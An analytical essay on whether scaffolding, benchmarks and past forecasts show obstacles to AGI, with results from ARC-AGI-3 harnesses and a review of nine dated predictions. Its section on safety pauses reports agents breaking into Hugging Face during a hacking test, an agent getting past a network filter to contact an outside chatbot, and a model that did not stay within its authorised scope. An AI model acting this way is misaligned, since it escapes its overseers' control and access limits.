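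Knowing what to write down is a cognitive skill too, and models may be improving at it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists newer results in which Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, scored 79.3% with the Standard harness and 97.7% with the Adapter. That 18-point gap is less than half of Astra's at the same setting.

### Which part of the software matters

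The two harnesses differ in several ways. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, changed one harness feature at a time and had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash play four of the public games.

| Old moves | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | Discarded | 9 |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63 |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 36 |
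| Summarised | No | Kept | 72 |

Summaries made the biggest difference. Removing the invitation to take notes, a single sentence in the instructions, lowered the score by 27 points. These numbers are uncertain, though, because they rest on one run per game and set-up. When Lencevicius repeated one game with the Standard set-up, the score fell from 58 to 18. He had also chosen games in which the Adapter was already known to help.

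His other experiment is more reliable. An agent saw a fact, the software deleted it, and the agent later needed it to choose among ten options. A cheap OpenAI model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't, which is no better than guessing. So the museum's agent can safely forget the March sales file, which it can reopen, but not something the manager mentioned once in the chat.

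### Measuring the gain in training compute

One way to judge the importance of such improvements is to ask how much extra training would have the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, and a model trained with ten times the compute scores 50%. Giving the original model a web browser raises its score to 47%. If scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the browser is worth

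10^(7/10) ≈ 5

times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate how much more training compute would match the gains from tools, better prompts, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and other improvements. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. The fine-tuning that some improvements needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

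The compute multiple applies only to the test used to measure it. Giving a model a calculator might raise its score on a long division test as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would, but have no effect on its score on a letter-writing test.

More recent studies mostly report the gain from scaffolding in points. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let models rewrite their own notes, instructions and tools while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3% to 77.5%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. On one game, Terra rose from 12% to 100%. The notes alone accounted for less than half of each model's overall gain.

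By late November 2026, the best published score with the Standard harness was 81.2%, by Fable 5.2. That was still below Astra's September score with the Adapter, despite more than two months of new models.

### Whether the gains last

On 3 February 2026, the leading system on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of grid puzzles, scored 72.9%. Its developer, Johan Land, had built software around existing commercial models rather than training a new one. By 12 February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%.

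Deep Think has scaffolding too, so this result doesn't show a bare model beating scaffolding. Google describes Deep Think as a mode that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, so something has to run those attempts and combine them. Land's scaffolding was outside the models, while Google's is behind the interface that customers use, where outsiders often can't tell how much of it there is. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that even the models in its own official tests may use tools that the testers can't see.

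The paper also predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolding will move into the models. Chain of thought began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way without being prompted to. Clever scaffolding may therefore give its builder only a brief lead, even if the idea behind it lasts for years.

Some scaffolding becomes unnecessary. ARC Prize reports that one winning entry in its 2026 competition got its best score with all of its extra components switched off.

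### Signs that scaffolding is binding

If scaffolding is the limit, the same model should score very differently with different harnesses, and better software should bring quick gains without retraining. Those gains should also carry over to new tasks. The Adapter's results fit all three predictions well. Its features came from OpenAI's ordinary products, and they helped on hidden games that nobody outside ARC Prize could study.

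Yet this is weak evidence that scaffolding is delaying AGI, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent already had both features. The Standard harness lowered a test score. Scaffolding would be a binding obstacle to AGI only if software much better than the best now in use would markedly speed up progress.

The main sign that the limit does not lie in the scaffolding is that each new task needs fresh engineering by people. In one experiment in *ARC-AGI-3*, a handcrafted harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Wang and colleagues found the same problem with harnesses that AI had improved automatically. They used 45 command-line tasks to improve a harness and 10 more to select the best version, then tested it on 34 new tasks. The average score on the new tasks across three models was 63.2% both before and after the changes to the harness.

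High scores on the public games are poor evidence that a harness will work on new ones, since engineers can study the public games in advance. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and tests the program against what happens in play. The idea is sensible, but the team reported the score itself, reran the games with low scores using another model, and kept the better results.

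Original research also seems to need more than better software, since most of the failures in one study by Kirgis and colleagues recurred with a different model and harness.

Models can now do some of the engineering themselves. Given a place to run code, Astra wrote separate programs for the game with the patrols to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. If a model could build what it needed for any new job, needing new software would no longer count against it. Researchers could test this by giving a model an unfamiliar month-long job and a bare computer, then comparing the result with the same model's result using software that engineers wrote for the job. Both versions would need the same budget, because the benefit of extra attempts can be mistaken for better scaffolding. In Wang and colleagues' command-line tests, running the original harness five times and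 letting the model pick its best attempt raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%.

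## How earlier predictions of obstacles have fared

Some of the claims that researchers and critics have made about obstacles to AGI are now old enough to judge. AI forecasting in general has a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from older forecasts that had already failed. Claims about obstacles should be easier to check, because a person can name a sign that should appear long before AGI does.

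The table below lists nine claims. Marcus made one in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), which also cites a forecast about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises some warning signs of AGI that Etzioni, a sceptic about the dangers of AI, published in 2020. The other claims come from Cremer and Whittlestone, AISI, Khoja, and Sarma and colleagues.

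| Claim by | Date | Sign named | Outcome by late 2026 | Did the wording allow a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists within five years | No radiologist replaced by 2022, according to Marcus | Partly: it had a date but no test of "better" |
| Etzioni | 2020 | Self-driving cars, AI doctors and simple language tests warn of AGI | Models passed the language tests; driverless cars work in some places | No |
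| Cremer and Whittlestone | 2020–2021 | Progress in flexible memory unlocks analogy, continual learning and other abilities | Models reason well about new problems but still lack lasting memory | No: it had no dates or thresholds |
| Marcus | 2022 | Larger models falter on reasoning, common sense and truthfulness | Reasoning improved greatly; confident false answers persist | No: he wrote only that limits "may" be near |
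| AISI | October 2025 | Models complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2030 | Probably ahead of the trend | Yes, in 2030 |
| AISI | October 2025 | Models that adapt their own weights move beyond lab demonstrations | One coding product learns from its users as a group | Partly |
| Khoja | October 2025 | A model scores at least 95% on the AGI test by the end of 2028 (50% chance) | Not yet due | Yes |
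| Sarma and colleagues | 2026 | AI completes multiweek software projects alone | Some very large jobs done, but many failures on shorter ones | No: it had no success rate |
| Sarma and colleagues | 2026 | AI substantially automates over half of AI research | 26% by one company's own measure | Only with a definition of "substantially" |

The two claims with the clearest wording, on month-long tasks and Khoja's score, are not due for years.

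### Why most of the claims escape a verdict

Etzioni's language tests included Winograd schemas, questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Language models learned to answer such questions years ago. Whether self-driving cars have arrived depends on what counts as "fully" autonomous. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, but LeCun maintains that AI has not mastered fully autonomous driving.

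Cremer and Whittlestone's map has an arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning, which can be tested even though it has no date. GPT-5 could not store long-term memories, yet it did fairly well at reasoning about new problems, which often involves spotting an abstract similarity. Either the arrow is wrong or a context window counts as flexible memory, and their definition of flexible memory is too loose to settle which. An arrow also means only that one advance makes another more likely, so a single exception can't refute the map.

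In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus suggested that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". This is more cautious than the title, which is easy to count as a failure because GPT-4 came out a year later. He cited research in which larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story in which someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued the story with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

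Models have become far better at reasoning since then, though partly through methods that Marcus could count as new ideas rather than scaling. He was more accurate about truthfulness. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, a claim nobody can settle yet.

Marcus could have based a much better prediction on a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that creates a new dungeon each time. In that contest, a program with hand-written rules beat the best neural network by three to one. If he had predicted that no neural network would catch up by the end of 2025, readers could now check whether he was right.

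AISI's sign for continual learning has a different weakness, because it can appear while the obstacle remains. Cursor's Composer arguably meets it, but an insurance office still can't buy an assistant that learns its clients' habits.

RAND gave planners two triggers for revising forecasts that put AGI far off. By one reading, the software trigger was met when a model converted 500,000 lines of code to another language. That trigger sets no success rate, so one impressive case can meet it. In October, however, agents working without help still failed to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's ordinary research work.

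Whether the trigger about research has fired depends on the measure. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The trigger has fired if measured by lines of code, but is only about halfway there if measured by the share of work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%.

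Sarma and colleagues warn elsewhere against treating such signs as trip wires that set off an automatic response. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and gained huge numbers of users, and no single milestone changed policy much. Their warning is compatible with using the signs to start a review, but people would still have to agree that a sign had appeared.

The report's list of indicators was soon out of date. In early 2026, the report named ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as tests on which leading models scored well below experts, and proposed using such tests to judge whether current methods can achieve genuine reasoning. Another chapter already put Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2. By September, OpenAI was reporting scores of at least 95% on both ARC-AGI-2 and the hardest part of FrontierMath, and researchers still disagreed about what current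 methods can achieve.

### Errors in both directions

Experts have often underestimated progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and skilled forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Scores can rise quickly. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best model solved about 5% of the original problems in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared a corrected set saturated 14 months later.

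AISI's extrapolation may also prove too slow. It assumed that time horizons double every seven months. On METR's current tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was about three hours, so six months later the trend predicted

3 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 5.4 hours

Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, but the confidence interval started at 5 hours, so this result alone can't rule out the slower trend.

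Surveys of AI researchers have also shifted toward expecting faster progress. Between two surveys a year apart, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. This doesn't prove that the older prediction was wrong.

Predictions about robots, driverless cars and workplace agents have often been too early. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Nautilus, Tesla announced a humanoid robot in 2021 by showing a person in a costume. Elon Musk later said the robot business would outgrow the car business. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has since moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

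Even people who use AI every day can overrate it. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is a reason to distrust any sign that relies on users' impressions.

The same person can underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much that will change work. A developer can train a model on thousands of questions like those in a test, but hospital work also involves rare cases, regulators and patients who want to talk to someone. Hinton may have been roughly right about how well software would read scans and still wrong about the need for radiologists.

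### Why famous failures are a poor sample

People remember wrong predictions more readily than right ones. Suppose that critics make 100 claims about obstacles and half turn out to be right. If writers retell 40% of the wrong claims but only 10% of the right ones, readers will hear of

50 × 0.4 = 20 failures

50 × 0.1 = 5 successes

and conclude that the critics were right a fifth of the time.

Claims with no deadline make the bias worse. The claim that AI will never write a great novel can be proved wrong but never proved right, whereas the claim that AI will write one by 2030 will be settled either way by then. A historian who counts only settled claims will therefore include predictions of "never" only when they have failed.

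A prediction can also change what it predicts. Cremer and Whittlestone worried that mapping the missing abilities might help researchers develop them. Moore's law, the forecast that chips would keep improving at a steady rate, had a similar effect. Gordon Moore said that companies kept pace with the forecast because they knew they would otherwise fall behind. If a laboratory removes an obstacle after reading a critic's description of it, the critic may have been right about the obstacle and wrong only about how long it would last.

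The nine claims in the table are famous or unusually specific, so we can't use them to estimate how often claims about obstacles in general are accurate. They are better evidence of how people word such claims.

### Tests that mislead

A faulty test can make models seem to have stopped improving. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so that rate doesn't apply to the other 362. But the 82 alone are 16% of the full set, so a perfect programmer could score as low as about 84%. If scores leveled off near there, an observer might conclude that models had reached a limit in programming.

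FrontierMath had a similar flaw. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong.

Test questions in the training data have the opposite effect and make a model look too good. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that when researchers hid one of the wrong answer options, GPT-4 correctly guessed what it was 57% of the time. Someone who knows history can pick the right answer to a history question, but could hardly guess the exact wording of a missing wrong one. OpenAI's audit also found that some of SWE-bench Verified was in the training data of leading models. A model that has memorized the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so a score well above the apparent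 ceiling would be suspicious.

A measure also becomes less informative once companies aim for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. LM Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous replies. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversational style, which differed substantially from the version it released publicly. Customers could therefore learn little from the ranking about the model they could use.

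Outsiders often can't tell how much a company has optimized a model for a particular test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day the company announced o3's score. This access makes the score harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the answers.

### Safety pauses that look like stagnation

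The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI stops improving after 2025. In this scenario, systems in 2030 can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but still need people to prompt them and check their work. The suggested causes are diminishing returns from larger models, a shortage of compute or other inputs, a fall in investment, and a lack of new algorithms. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

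In 2026 OpenAI slowed down because of security incidents, which aren't among those causes. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September another agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

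The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

A cancelled release can look like a limit followed by a breakthrough. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by one point a month and it normally releases a new one every three months. If it skips a release, its public score stays flat for six months and then jumps by six points, though the pace of research never changed. Pausing training, by contrast, does slow progress, but it doesn't show that the training would have failed.

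Other evidence from that autumn suggests that AI was still improving. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts came from a model it had not released, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

Companies could also use safety as an excuse for a disappointing model. Outside testers with access to the unreleased model could check this, as could anyone who compares the company's progress before and after the pause. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its scope is a real weakness of control, since nobody can leave such a model unsupervised for a month, but it is poor evidence that further training had stopped adding ability.

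### How to write a better sign

RAND's trigger about software projects would be more useful if it looked something like this:

> By 31 December 2028, a commercially available model will complete at least 20 of 40 unpublished software projects, each of which took a professional team two to six weeks. The model gets one attempt at each project, no human help, and a budget no larger than the team's wages. Clients decide whether to accept the work without knowing who did it.

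The date and the pass mark make it possible to judge whether the prediction was right. Using unpublished projects makes it hard for a developer to train on the answers, and allowing a single attempt stops the developer from reporting only its successes. Clients can notice tangled code that passes every automatic test, but they can also be unreasonable. A second professional team should therefore do each project first, and the organisers should replace any project on which the clients reject both teams' work.

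Forty projects are enough to separate a weak model from a fairly good one. If the projects are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing, while one that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 93% chance. With four projects and a pass mark of two, the weak model would pass about 35% of the time.

The forecast should also cover pauses. It could extend the deadline by the length of any announced pause, or let the testers use unreleased models.

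Even this sign wouldn't show which obstacle had been in the way. To find that out, people with rival explanations need to predict different results in advance. Suppose each client commissions ten projects in a row and often corrects the model's work. Someone who blames the lack of continual learning should expect the model to repeat, on the tenth project, mistakes that the client corrected on the first. Someone who blames unreliability should expect new mistakes throughout, and more of them on longer projects.

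Repeating the same measurement is valuable too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks models from different companies on AISI's own tasks, so the companies can't choose conditions that favor their own models. Each model normally attempts each task ten times, which reduces the role of luck. On software tasks that take an expert at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

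Forecasters would learn more from their mistakes if somebody recorded all their claims at the time, including the unremarkable ones. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a public record of each forecaster's accuracy. The record should count false alarms as well as misses, or a forecaster could look good by predicting every possible breakthrough. But someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may still be bad at predicting AGI, and no tournament can check that in advance.
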